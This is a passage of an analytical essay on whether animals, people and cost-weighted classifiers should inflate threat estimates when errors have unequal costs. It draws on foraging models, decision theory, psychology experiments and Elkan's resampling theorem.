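Koops and Abrahams (1998), in *Life history and the fitness consequences of imperfect information*, rebuilt Bouskila and Blumstein's model. An animal chooses 25 times between two feeding places. In the safe place, it finds one unit of food 15% of the time and a predator kills it on 0.01% of visits. In the risky place, it finds two units 80% of the time, but a predator kills it on 4% of visits. Each choice uses one unit of energy, and the animal starves if its reserves fall to three units. The animal plans its choices to maximise its fitness, but its estimate of the 4%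 risk may be wrong. Koops and Abrahams then calculated how well its plan works at the true risk.

Bouskila and Blumstein assumed that every animal alive at the end with more than three units is equally fit. On that assumption, an animal loses less than 0.1% of its fitness if it estimates the risk at between 2.4% and 9.8%. Overestimating does little harm because the animal only ends up thinner, which doesn't affect its fitness unless it starves. An animal that underestimates the risk goes to the risky place too often. Bouskila and Blumstein concluded that if accuracy has a downside, animals should use simple rules that overestimate the risk.

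Abrams (1994), in *Should prey overestimate the risk of predation*, disagreed. In his models, an animal chooses how hard to look for food, and looking harder increases its danger by an amount it does not know exactly. If underestimating the danger reduces fitness less than overestimating it does, the animal should behave as though the danger were smaller than it is. When the animal must trade danger against starvation, the better direction of error usually depends on the third derivative of starvation with respect to risk, which measures how the curvature changes as the animal takes more risk. A positive value favours underestimation and a negative one favours overestimation, provided the uncertainty is not too large. Abrams found plausible starvation curves of both kinds.

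In their reply, *Prey under stochastic conditions should probably overestimate predation risk* (1995), Bouskila, Blumstein and Mangel objected that the two models were not comparable because Abrams's left out chance. They added that Bouskila had tried other relationships between food and fitness and still found that prey should overestimate risk. In *Overestimation Versus Underestimation of Predation Risk* (1995), Abrams answered that none of those relationships met his conditions for underestimation.

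Koops and Abrahams tested this by keeping Bouskila and Blumstein's model, including its element of chance, and changing only how fitness depends on the animal's final reserves. The table uses their results to show which beliefs an animal can hold about a true risk of 4% while losing less than 0.1% of its fitness.

| How fitness depends on reserves | Beliefs with almost no cost | Cheaper direction of error |
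|---|---|---|
| All or nothing at the starvation level | 2.4% to 9.8% | overestimating |
| Rises in a straight line to a maximum | 1.6% to 5.4% | underestimating |
| Rises quickly, then more slowly | 3.2% to 4.4% | underestimating |
| Rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off | 3.2% to 6.8% | overestimating |
| Abrams's own equation | 2.6% to 5.2% | underestimating |

So Abrams was right that the favoured bias can go in either direction, even in a model that includes chance. Bouskila's alternative relationships resembled the one in the fourth row, which explains why he kept finding overestimation. But Abrams's equation does not reliably favour underestimation. When Koops and Abrahams let fitness reach its maximum at five units of energy instead of ten, the range for that equation became 3.4% to 10%, which favours overestimation. They concluded that no general prediction is possible.

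This exchange addresses a different question from Johnson and Fowler's model, namely which errors do the least harm when an animal cannot avoid errors. The foragers do weigh costs and choose the best plan for the risk they believe they face, so none can do better than one with an accurate belief. Johnson and colleagues describe Bouskila and Blumstein as finding that animals that overestimate the risk have lower mortality than unbiased ones. In the rebuilt model, this can be true only of deaths by predation, because the accurate animal has the best chance of avoiding both predators and starvation.

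Bias can still help an animal whose estimates vary widely if it makes no allowance for that variation. Under the all-or-nothing assumption, if estimates vary by up to 3.5 percentage points either way around the true 4%, some fall below 2.4% and lead the animal into danger. Centring them on 6% instead keeps them all in the range where errors do little harm. An engineer who knew about the variation would not need this bias, because a program could treat the reading as evidence and calculate a probability from it.

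False beliefs might also help an animal learn. Berger-Tal and Avgar (2012), in *The Glass is Half-Full*, simulated animals arriving in unfamiliar surroundings and found that those that overestimated the quality of the place explored more and so learned its true quality faster. If the animals could remember where food was, the optimists ended up fitter than animals with unbiased estimates. An animal that valued exploration correctly could get this benefit without a false belief. The argument also does not support exaggerated threat estimates, since an animal that overestimates danger will explore less.

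### Preparing for a number and making one choice

Some statistical reports should give a number above the expected value when underestimating does more harm than overestimating. That applies to a different problem, so it doesn't justify a cautious agent inflating its threat estimate.

Suppose a guard must decide how many hostile visitors to prepare for. Each one beyond that number costs 9, and each unnecessary preparation costs 1. Statisticians call this asymmetric linear loss, because the cost grows in proportion to the size of the error but at different rates in the two directions. If the guard prepares for one more visitor, the extra preparation saves 9 if the true number turns out higher and wastes 1 if it does not. The guard should keep adding preparations until these balance:

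9 × P(true number is higher) = P(true number is not higher).

The probability on the right is then 0.9, so the guard should prepare for the 90th percentile, which the true number exceeds only one time in ten. Suppose the number of hostile visitors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, treated as a continuous range. The average is then 50 and the 90th percentile is 90. The guard's average loss is 125 when preparing for 50 and 45 when preparing for 90.

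The guard decides to prepare for 90 hostile visitors but still expects 50, and should say 50 to anyone who asks how many are likely. An agent that can pass on only one number, and knows that others will use it as the level of preparation, should report 90. Passing on the full probability distribution would be better, because a colleague with a cost ratio of 3 needs the 75th percentile.

The choice between trusting a single stranger and protecting oneself works differently, even when the agent is unsure how likely the stranger is to be hostile. Suppose the stranger is equally likely to come from a group in which 2% are hostile or one in which 14% are. The expected loss from trusting is 0.18 for the safer group and 1.26 for the other, which averages to 0.72. The expected loss from protection is 0.98 and 0.86 respectively, which averages to 0.92, so the agent should trust the stranger.

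The agent gets the same answer by using the average probability, 8%, which is below its threshold of 10%. This always works for a single yes-or-no decision, because each option's expected loss changes linearly with the probability. The average already gives the higher possible probability its proper weight, so uncertainty about the probability is no reason to inflate it. An agent that acts on the 90th percentile of its uncertainty would use 14%, protect itself and lose an extra 0.2 on average.

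But the uncertainty does matter if the agent can investigate before deciding. If it learned which group the stranger came from, it would trust members of the safer group, with an average loss of 0.18, and protect itself against the others, with a loss of 0.86. Its overall average loss would be 0.52, so the information is worth up to 0.2. An agent that already knew the stranger came from a single group with 8% hostile members would gain nothing from this check. Both agents should estimate the threat at 8%, but only the one that is unsure of the group has a reason to check.

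The high estimates of risk that regulators publish in Nichols and Zeckhauser's account may therefore be useful for setting a safety margin, but they are too high for deciding whether to ban a product.

### The mouse and the cat

Kurzban (2012), in *Mice Managing Mistakes*, explains what is lost when an estimate is distorted, using the example of a mouse that sees cheese across a trench. The mouse can estimate the benefit of the cheese (B) from its size, the harm of falling (C) from the trench's depth, and the chance of a successful jump (p) from the trench's width. It should jump when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. The estimates may be wrong, but no other rule makes better use of them.

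A mouse could make the same choices by replacing p with a false probability p′. It would raise p′ when the benefit of the cheese outweighed the harm of a fall, lower it when the reverse was true, and jump whenever p′ was above 0.5. Kurzban points out that this is strange, because the mouse needs the true p, B and C to find the right p′, so it has already done the whole calculation before it replaces the true estimate with a false one.

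Suppose a mouse has a 70% chance of clearing a trench to reach some cheese. If the cheese is worth 1 and a fall does 4 units of harm, jumping has an expected gain of 0.7 and an expected loss of 1.2, so a mouse with accurate beliefs stays where it is. A mouse that builds the stakes into its beliefs multiplies the odds of success by 1/4, which lowers its estimate from 70% to 37%, and it also stays. Then a cat arrives, and the mouse can escape only by jumping the trench or running for a hole that it has a 50% chance of reaching. It now needs to know which route is more likely to succeed. The accurate mouse jumps and survives 70% of the time. The other mouse believes its chance of clearing the trench is only 37%, so it runs for the hole and survives 50% of the time.

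Kurzban allows that such false beliefs are possible. If other mice admired bravery, for example, a mouse that overrated its chances would gain their respect. But he argues that the mouse could count this respect as a benefit of jumping and keep its estimate accurate. He accepts that false beliefs may be useful for persuasion, but expects accurate ones to be more useful for decisions, other things being equal.

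His objection that the mouse must know p, B and C first is strong when the stakes change from one occasion to the next, as they do with pieces of cheese, but weaker against a fixed bias. An animal that always multiplies the odds of a predator by nine need not calculate the stakes, and it may never have had an accurate estimate to discard. But the bias still harms it when the cat arrives, because it overrates the danger in every decision, including a choice between two escape routes where it has no reason to favour either error.

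Most models of evolution give the animal only one decision, so they can easily leave out this harm. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, which models how prey respond to signs of a predator, mentions that animals with sophisticated minds reuse the same mental systems for several tasks, but its model leaves out the resulting trade-offs between tasks. A bias that looks harmless in such a model may harm an animal that also uses the estimate for other decisions.

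### Three uses of an inflated 10%

If a stranger has a 0.1 probability of being hostile, an agent that multiplies the odds by nine believes the probability is 0.5. This distortion doesn't change its decision about precautions, so any harm comes from the other ways it uses the 0.5 estimate.

Suppose the agent must also decide whether to attack the stranger first, and that a miss (sparing a hostile stranger) is only 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm (attacking a peaceful one). The threshold for attacking is then 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The agent holds back with an accurate estimate of 0.1 but attacks with the inflated estimate of 0.5. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, attacking does 0.9 units on average and holding back does 0.15. The agent will make this mistake with every stranger whose true probability of being hostile is between 6.9% and 40%. It could correct for the inflation by raising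 this threshold to 0.86, but then every decision that uses the estimate needs its own correction.

Johnson and colleagues cite Tetlock's argument that it is better for states to err by overestimating how aggressive others are and arming in response. But a state needs only a low threshold for action to arm as a precaution. If it also believes the inflated estimate, it may consider a first strike that the evidence does not justify.

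Even when the agent only has to decide whether to take precautions, it may count the cost ratio twice. This could happen in a program if one engineer inflated the estimates and another lowered the threshold without knowing that. Kurzban makes the same point about a mouse that calculates the expected value correctly and then adds a little confidence because the cheese is large. An agent that counts the ratio twice starts taking precautions at a true probability of 1/82, or about 1.2%, like the ally who received an inflated estimate. At that probability, it protects itself against 81 peaceful strangers for each hostile one.

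Pooling estimates can do even more harm. Suppose two observers start out thinking a stranger is equally likely to be hostile or peaceful. Each then sees independent evidence and accurately estimates the probability of hostility at 0.1. Since they started from even odds, each observer's evidence must be nine times as likely if the stranger is peaceful as if he is hostile. Together, the two pieces of evidence are 81 times as likely if he is peaceful, so the pooled odds of hostility are 1 to 81, a probability of about 0.012, and the observers should trust him.

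If each observer inflates the estimate before reporting it, both report 0.5. Since both started at 0.5, their reports seem to contain no evidence, and pooling them by the same method also gives 0.5. Together, the observers' original, accurate estimates were strong evidence that the stranger is peaceful, but the inflation removed all of it.

With slightly weaker evidence, the pooled estimate moves in the wrong direction. Suppose each observer starts at 50% and accurately lowers the probability of hostility to 15%. Their combined evidence lowers it to 3%, but each reports an inflated 61%, and pooling those reports gives 72%. Each extra report of 61% multiplies the pooled odds of hostility by about 1.6, so adding more such observers makes a probably peaceful stranger seem increasingly likely to be hostile.

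Averaging the reports would prevent the inflation from multiplying, but it would also waste evidence. Two independent observers at 0.1 would average 0.1, although their combined evidence justifies 0.012. If observers must use inflated estimates, they should pool accurate ones first and inflate only the result. Multiplying the combined odds of 1 to 81 by nine gives 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.1, well below the 0.5 cut-off for inflated estimates. The same method works when observers start from a base rate other than 50%, provided they count the base rate only once.

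A single agent can make this mistake if it inflates its estimate after each observation and starts from the inflated figure the next time. Suppose it starts with a 0.5 probability that the stranger is hostile. Reassuring evidence lowers this to 0.1, and the agent inflates it back to 0.5. More evidence of the same strength only repeats the cycle, so no amount of it will persuade the agent that the stranger is peaceful. To avoid this, the agent has to keep an accurate running estimate and inflate only a copy when it makes a decision. But it could then use the accurate estimate with a low action threshold instead.

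## Where the bias sits in people and animals

Cautious behaviour in people and animals can come from inflated threat estimates or low action thresholds. Behaviour alone doesn't show which, so experimenters have to measure the belief itself or vary the costs and the evidence separately.

### Telling belief from threshold

The most direct method is to ask people for a probability and pay them for accuracy. Suppose someone thinks a stranger has a 20% chance of being hostile. The experimenter charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the stranger is hostile and 0 if not. Reporting 0.2 costs 0.16 on average, while reporting 0.69 costs 0.40, so anyone who reports 0.69 probably believes it. Statisticians call a payment scheme that makes the honest report the best one a *proper scoring rule*.

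An experimenter can also change how bad each error is without changing the evidence. If people become more cautious but state the same probabilities, they have lowered their threshold for taking precautions. If the stated probabilities rise too, the change has affected either people's beliefs or how they report them. Even when the experimenter makes both errors equally bad, any remaining caution could come from an inflated estimate or from a low threshold that people inherit and cannot adjust.

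Experimenters can also change a detail that affects neither the costs nor the evidence, such as a picture of eyes or a word that hints at a hidden enemy. If choices change, the detail has probably set off some evolved response. But a threatening word might make people dread an error more without making them think danger is more likely, so here too experimenters need to ask people to estimate probabilities.

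Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, contrasts two methods, changing the payoffs and redirecting attention. Some people may give bad outcomes extra weight because they fear the consequences of misjudging them, and others because bad outcomes draw their attention. Changing the payoffs should affect only the first group, and redirecting attention only the second. She expects both causes to operate to some extent.

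Animals cannot state probabilities, but researchers can infer their beliefs from how they bet. A researcher could teach a bird to peck one key if a rustle came from a hawk and another if it came from the wind, with the same food reward for either correct answer. If 20% of rustles come from hawks, a bird with an accurate estimate should peck the wind key, even if it also flees from every rustle. A bird that overestimates the chance as 69% should peck the hawk key. Signal detection analysis, the usual way to study such data, cannot replace this test. It measures how readily a bird responds separately from how well it tells hawks from wind, but it cannot show whether a bird responds more readily because of an amplified signal or a lowered cut-off.

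### An experiment with unequal costs

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, varied both payoffs and a cue that had no bearing on them. About 670 people at the University of Zurich made 3,365 guesses about whether an urn was red or blue. In each round a participant rolled a die out of sight. The urn was red if the roll was 1 or 2 and blue otherwise, so red had a one-in-three chance. Typically 34 others then guessed in turn, each after seeing a private signal that gave the right colour 60% of the time.

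In some sessions, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3, whatever the urn's colour. In others, the stakes doubled to 6 francs when the urn was red. Mistaking a red urn for blue then left a participant 12 francs worse off than a correct guess, while mistaking a blue urn for red still left them 6 francs worse off. The share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%.

Under Bayes' rule, people could have changed their guesses this much without changing their beliefs. The odds of red start at 1 to 2. A red signal is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely from a red urn as from a blue one, so it raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. A blue signal lowers the probability to 0.25. The threshold for guessing red is 0.5 when the errors are equally costly and 0.33 when the cost ratio is 2, so the best guess after a red signal changes from blue to red even though the probability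 is still 0.43.

| Private signal | Probability of red | Best guess, equal costs | Best guess, doubled cost for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.43 | blue | red |
| Blue | 0.25 | blue | blue |

With the doubled stakes, someone who has seen a red signal gains 0.86 francs on average by guessing red and loses as much by guessing blue, so that person should guess red even while believing blue is more likely.

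Participants who followed the calculation perfectly, and could not see each other's guesses, would never guess red when costs are equal. When the cost for red doubles, they would guess red whenever their signal is red, which happens 47% of the time on average. The predicted rise of 47 percentage points is close to the actual rise of 42.

But both actual shares are higher than predicted. When costs are equal, careless guessing can explain the excess, because any departure from always guessing blue adds red guesses. It cannot explain the other share, 58.8%, because random guesses would pull that share towards 50%. Imitation or dice that happened to favour red could have raised it, but so could inflated beliefs about how likely the costlier colour was.

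Participants never stated a probability, so the experiment cannot rule out that last possibility. Someone who doubled the odds of red in response to the stakes would believe 0.60 after a red signal and 0.40 after a blue one and, with a cut-off of 0.5, would make exactly the guesses in the table. Participants' answers depended on the payoffs even though the question was worded as one about belief. The screens that Efferson and colleagues reproduce asked "What do you think, which urn was selected?" and offered the two colours as answers.

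In half of the treatments, participants saw all the earlier guesses in their round. This had no clear effect on the average share of red guesses, but when the costs were unequal, some groups settled mostly on red and others mostly on blue. A group can therefore become cautious because its members copy one another, even if nobody has a distorted belief about what the evidence shows.

### The prime that did nothing

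The cue in the experiment was based on the hypothesis of hyperactive agency detection, which holds that people overestimate the chance that a hidden agent is behind an event. The proposed reason is that, for our ancestors, missing a hidden enemy was worse than suspecting one who was not there. Half of the treatments used the words "reward" and "punish" to describe the payoffs for a red urn as acts of an agent. The neutral version described the same amounts of money as rises or falls in income. The wording had no detectable effect on guesses.

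This does not show that people lack the bias. Efferson and colleagues accept that their wording may have activated it too weakly to notice, or not at all, although they add that another recent study also found no evidence of hyperactive agency detection. Participants made thousands of guesses, but everyone in a session received the same treatment and there were only 20 sessions, so the result is less precise than the number of guesses suggests. The screen also reminded participants of the odds of the die, which left less room for imagination than a noise in a dark wood does.

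A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because Efferson and colleagues expected the wording to make participants want to appease the hidden agent, and people can want to do that without thinking the agent is more likely to exist. They suggest a stronger version for future research, in which real people play the unseen agents and imitate chance events.

### How strong a bias has to be

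The model behind the experiment describes what a distorted belief would do to learning. People try to find out whether a situation is dangerous from signals that they think are right with probability q̂. In a safe situation, the signals they perceive are actually right with a lower probability, q̂ − α, so α measures how often a biased mind turns a reassuring signal into an alarming one. Nobody knows about the bias. Efferson and colleagues prove that in a safe situation the belief in danger rises on average only if it is currently below

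α / (2q̂ − 1).

The formula follows from comparing how often people expect alarming signals with how often they get them. Someone who puts the chance of danger at p expects an alarming signal with probability pq̂ + (1 − p)(1 − q̂), which equals 1 − q̂ + p(2q̂ − 1). In a safe situation, alarming signals arrive with probability 1 − q̂ + α. On average, a Bayesian's belief in danger stays the same if alarming signals arrive as often as expected and rises if they arrive more often, which happens when α is greater than p(2q̂ − 1).

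If q̂ is 0.6, the divisor is 0.2, and an α of 0.2 is enough to raise the limit to 1. The belief in danger then rises from any starting point. With that much bias, a safe situation produces alarms 60% of the time, as often as people expect from a dangerous one, so they cannot recognise safety.

If q̂ is 0.9, the divisor is 0.8, and an α of 0.1 gives a limit of only 1/8. After one signal, people who start at 50% move to 26% on average, which is the right direction despite their bias, but people who start at 5% move the wrong way, to about 7%. Efferson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for these biases in people whose beliefs are already close to the truth.

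They also mistakenly state that α cannot exceed 0.1 when q̂ is 0.9. By their own definition, α can be as large as q̂, and 0.1 is the limit on a separate distortion that operates in dangerous situations. With q̂ at 0.9, an α of 0.8 would also make the belief in danger rise from any starting point. A strong enough bias can therefore mislead people even when signals are reliable, although reliable signals make them harder to mislead.

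A biased person who keeps observing signals at first hand can still come arbitrarily close to the truth, so Efferson and colleagues' conclusion that any bias prevents this is too strong. In the example with an α of 0.1, 80% of the signals in a safe situation are still reassuring, and each lowers the log-odds of danger by as much as an alarm raises them. After enough signals, almost everyone will be nearly certain of safety. The average belief in danger can rise at first only because a few people receive several alarms in a row and become very frightened.

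As in the experiment, making one error worse than the other strongly affected choices in simulations of 201 people deciding one after another. Many people could choose the cautious option even though the belief in danger was low. Beliefs moved consistently away from the truth only when the simulated people were biased. The bias in those runs was extreme (α = 0.5, q̂ = 0.6), making a safe situation look dangerous 90% of the time.

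### Asking people how likely a disaster is

If unequal harm from errors distorts beliefs, people should judge a terrible event more probable than a mild one when the evidence is the same. Real events make poor tests because terrible ones tend to be rarer and get more news coverage. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, therefore used a fictional scenario set in an orchard.

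Online participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count, each standing for an apple tree. They estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter who picked an apple at random would pick one from a yellow tree. For some participants the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous apples, and for others the apples were merely sour. Everyone saw the same three grids, in which yellow trees made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the orchard.

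Participants gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. The effect appeared in a first study of 73 participants with usable data, a repeat with 100, and a version with new colours and proportions and more than 200 participants. But the effect was small. The type of apple accounted for 9%, 4% and 2% of the variation between participants. Based on the published statistics, the estimates differed by about 5, 3 and 3 percentage points.

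An agent that puts all its caution into its estimates would show a far larger difference. If it treated overlooking a poisonous apple as 9 times as bad as avoiding a good one, it would report 90% for an orchard in which half the trees are poisonous. Moving from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the first mistake is surely more than 1.2 times as bad as the second. If people in the orchard studies are cautious enough about poison, most of their caution must come from something other than these estimates.

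Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), reports two studies in which the severity of an outcome had no effect on estimates of its probability. In the scenario, a bomber short of fuel must drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle that contains both a river and land. The bomb is harmless in the river but explodes on land. The land is a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other. Participants gave similar estimates of the chance of hitting land in both versions, and drawing a grid over the map to make it more like the orchard did not change the result.

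Harris thinks control explains the difference. The farmer can still keep his daughter out of the orchard, so an estimate that is too low could lead to her death, while nobody can do anything about the bomb. Harris reports that two further studies supported this explanation. The bomber studies are weak evidence by themselves. They had 61 and 110 usable participants and margins of error of about 5 and 3 percentage points, so an effect as small as the one in the later orchard studies could have gone undetected.

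Weber's theory explains why control would matter. She argues that when people have to give one number for something uncertain, they shift it towards the less harmful error. A patient who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may skip the check-ups that would save her life, while one who overestimates it has a few unnecessary appointments. Weber and Denis Hilton had found that people who considered skin cancer and stomach upsets equally common took "slight chance" to mean a higher probability when it referred to cancer.

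The same shift appears in judgements that don't involve probability. Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner asked people to judge the true value of a used car from several estimates. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. In Weber's illustration, someone has estimates of $2,300 and $1,800 and trusts the first more. That person would value the car at $2,150 from a neutral position, $2,025 as a buyer and $2,275 as a seller.

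Giving a number is then an action in which errors in each direction have unequal consequences, so a person may give a shifted number while holding an accurate belief. Harris describes no payment for accuracy in the orchard studies, so a participant may have raised the number to warn the farmer. Paying for accuracy would test this, because a shift that was only a warning should disappear.

Weber also warns against inferring beliefs from choices between gambles, because the weight people give an outcome when they choose depends on both how likely they think it is and how much they fear misjudging the gamble. She cites experiments in which people asked directly for probabilities gave estimates with little systematic distortion.

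### Sounds, sexual interest and streaks

In *Adaptive rationality*, error management theorists Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) attribute some distorted judgements to one kind of error being more harmful than the opposite error. Their examples include the tendency to hear approaching sounds as closer than they are, which John Neuhoff studied, and men's overestimation of women's sexual interest. They hold that evolution favours true beliefs only to the extent that those beliefs help people survive and reproduce.

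Listeners' early estimates of when an approaching sound source will arrive could reflect inflated beliefs about the threat, but they could also include a safety margin. A listener asked for a single arrival time may give the time to be ready by, while knowing that the source will probably take longer. An experimenter could test this by asking how likely the source is to arrive within, for example, five seconds, and paying for accurate answers.

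Safety margins are less likely to explain how people judge sexual interest when they are only watching. In a 1982 experiment that McKay and Efferson describe, Antonia Abbey had unacquainted men and women talk in pairs while hidden observers rated them. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did. The observers were not deciding whether to approach anyone, so they risked neither rejection nor a missed opportunity. McKay and Efferson count this among the studies that suggest distorted belief, though they allow that the male and female observers may have started from different but justified expectations.

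When men and women disagree about how much sexual interest a woman is showing, the men may see too much or the women too little. Researchers can ask the woman being watched, but they have to trust that she reports her interest fully. *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?*, by Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban, reopened the question in 2015. Two years later, Damian Murray and colleagues concluded from a preregistered study that men do overestimate women's interest.

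Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett tested people on a task in which neither kind of mistake was worse than the other. Participants searched for fruit, bird nests and other things on a computer, and after each attempt they guessed whether the next would succeed. Every correct guess earned the same amount, and wrong guesses lost them nothing. Participants expected streaks of every kind of item, even though the sequences were as random as coin tosses, and they kept expecting streaks even with practice.

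This experiment prompted McKay and Efferson's objection that betting on streaks in fair coin tosses loses no money and so doesn't prove that people believe in streaks. They suggest replacing the experiment's shuffled sequence with tosses of two coins in turn, one that usually gives a success and one that usually gives a failure. If the coins give successes 80% and 20% of the time, a success is followed by another only 32% of the time. Someone who keeps betting on streaks will be wrong about two times in three after a success, so continuing to do so would be good evidence of a false belief. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Wilke and Peter Todd later studied people's predictions in sequences where successes tended to alternate as well as in ones where they clustered, and concluded that the predictions reflect an expectation that resources come in clumps.

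Even a clear result of this kind would provide little evidence about whether one kind of error does more harm than the other. Haselton and colleagues, including Wilke, classify the expectation of streaks as a rule of thumb suited to a world where fruit and other resources grow in clumps. People could have evolved that expectation even if searching too long and giving up too soon had always been equally harmful.

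## How cost-weighted training changes predicted probabilities

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes. Engineers often make a classifier cautious by *cost-weighted training*, in which errors on hostile examples count for more. If the program learns as well as it can, this inflates its threat estimates, as in the running example. Anyone who knows the training rule can calculate the distortion, whereas psychologists have to infer from ratings and bets whether unequal costs have distorted someone's beliefs.

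### What the training rule rewards

Many classifiers that produce probabilities learn by minimising log loss. If a classifier gives a stranger a probability q of being hostile, its penalty is −ln q when the stranger is hostile and −ln(1 − q) when the stranger is peaceful. For a hostile stranger, the penalty is 0.69 if q is 50% and 4.6 if q is 1%.

Suppose a large group of strangers look alike to the program, and a share η (eta) of them are hostile. Its average loss on the group is

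L(q) = −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when

η/q = (1 − η)/(1 − q), so q = η.

The best prediction is therefore the true share. If 10% of the group are hostile, the average loss is 0.33 for a prediction of 0.1 and 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the squared penalty that experimenters use to get honest probabilities from people.

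Now multiply the loss on hostile examples by a weight w. The average becomes −wη ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q), and the same steps give

wη/q = (1 − η)/(1 − q), so q = wη / (wη + 1 − η).

When hostile cases are weighted by w = 9 and make up 10% of the total, the accurate prediction of 0.1 has an average loss of 2.17, compared with 1.25 for a prediction of 0.5. Training pushes the program towards 0.5 because that prediction minimizes the weighted loss. A true 5% becomes 32% and a true 20% becomes 69%, the same figures that came from multiplying the odds by the cost ratio.

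In terms of odds, the formula is q/(1 − q) = w × η/(1 − η), so weighting raises the log-odds of every prediction by ln w, or 2.20 when w is 9. A constant shift cannot change the order in which the program ranks strangers. Weighting should therefore make all the program's threat estimates too high without changing its ability to tell enemies from friends.

### Copying and discarding examples

Engineers can get the same result by changing the training data. Suppose a program is trained on examples of 10,000 strangers, 500 of them hostile. Among these strangers, 200 hostile ones and 950 peaceful ones conceal their identity, so the true hostile share of concealers is 200/1,150, or 17%. If the engineer includes each hostile example nine times, the training data contain 1,800 hostile concealers and 950 peaceful ones, a hostile share of 65%. If the engineer keeps only a random ninth of the peaceful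 examples, the data contain 200 hostile concealers and about 106 peaceful ones, which is also 65%. Applying the weighting formula to the original 17% gives 65% as well.

Many engineers balance the data instead of choosing w from the costs. They copy hostile examples or discard peaceful ones until the two classes are equally large. Here that makes w equal to 19, the number of peaceful strangers per hostile one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program then takes precautions whenever the true probability is above 5%, the base rate. That threshold is right for a cost ratio of 19, too cautious for a ratio of 9, and not cautious enough for a ratio of 99.

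### Elkan's theorem

Elkan worked out how to choose the amount of resampling. Suppose a learning method acts when its prediction exceeds p₀, and the engineer wants it to act when the true probability exceeds p\*. The number of negative examples, here the peaceful ones, should be multiplied by

[p\* / (1 − p\*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

For a desired threshold of 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.5, the factor is 1/9. If the cut-off is 0.25, the factor is 1/3, as with the agent in the first section that tripled the odds and acted above 0.25.

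Elkan proves this from a second theorem about base rates. If the base rate changes but hostile and peaceful agents each still look the same, every individual's odds of being hostile change by the same factor as the base-rate odds. Keeping one peaceful example in nine changes the base-rate odds from 1:19 to 9:19, which is a base rate of 32%. This is the inflated base rate that produced the same caution in the first section.

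The factor applies to the number of peaceful examples already in the data. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* summarises Elkan's method as matching the proportion of the two classes to the ratio of the costs, which is correct only if the classes were originally equally common. If 5% of strangers are hostile, an engineer who took that summary literally would train on nine hostile examples for every peaceful one. This gives each hostile example a weight of 171, and the program takes precautions when the probability of hostility is above 0.6%.

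Elkan recommends leaving the training data alone and calculating decisions from the resulting probabilities. He argues that rebalancing the data has little effect on several standard methods. A Bayesian classifier learns a separate description of each class, so rebalancing changes only its estimate of the base rate. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of questions, and Elkan proves that under one measure of a good question, the base rate doesn't affect which question is chosen. He expects only small effects under other measures. Pruning, which removes branches that seem unhelpful, is more sensitive to the base rate. When enemies are rare, one popular method often prunes the whole tree down to a single answer, which is that everyone is peaceful.

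### Undoing the distortion

Solving the weighting formula for η gives its inverse:

η = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

With w = 9, a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5), or 0.1, and a prediction of 0.69 becomes 0.2. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction of this kind for models trained on resampled data. In its simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated. The corrected models were generally better calibrated and ranked patients just as well.

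Converting a prediction back to a calibrated probability requires knowing the weight w, since a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to 10% if w was 9, 5% if it was 19 and 1% if it was 99. An auditor who doesn't know w could estimate the shift from a sample of ordinary strangers, each already known to be a threat or not.

Even knowing the weight is not enough to recover the original probability if training includes regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme models. Suppose half of a group of strangers are hostile, and training adds a penalty of 0.05 times the squared log-odds of the prediction. Without weighting, the program correctly predicts 0.5, where the log-odds and the penalty are both zero. With w = 9, it would predict 0.9 without the penalty, but predicts 0.86 with it. Inverting the weighting then gives 0.41 instead of 0.5.

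A model too simple for its task causes another error. If the true relation between evidence and hostility is curved and the model can only fit a straight line, the line must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. Weighting hostile examples more heavily improves the fit where enemies are common and worsens it elsewhere. Applying the inverse can lower the line again, but it cannot restore the slope the line would have had without weighting.

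Synthetic examples break Elkan's assumption that the mix of examples within each class stays the same. The popular method SMOTE creates new examples of the rare class by picking points between existing ones. If some enemies come alone at night and others come in large groups by day, SMOTE may produce examples of enemies that come in small groups at dusk, even though no such enemies exist. Weighting the original examples can't reproduce this change.

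The inverse also magnifies small errors when predictions are close to 1. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, found this in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the models to predict wildfires caused by people in part of Alberta. Each example covered a 10-by-10-kilometre square on one day, and only 0.06% of the training examples contained a fire. They kept all the fires and between 1% and 10% of the other examples, applied the inverse, and added up the predicted probabilities for 2012 to 2016.

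Even with the inverse applied, the highest predicted number of fires was more than 40% above the lowest when the researchers varied how many examples they discarded and how many variables each tree could consider at each step. If the inverse had worked, the totals would have been about the same, because neither choice affects how many fires there are. In simulated data, where about 2% of cases were positive, the highest average was nearly 20% above the lowest, and almost all the estimates were too high.

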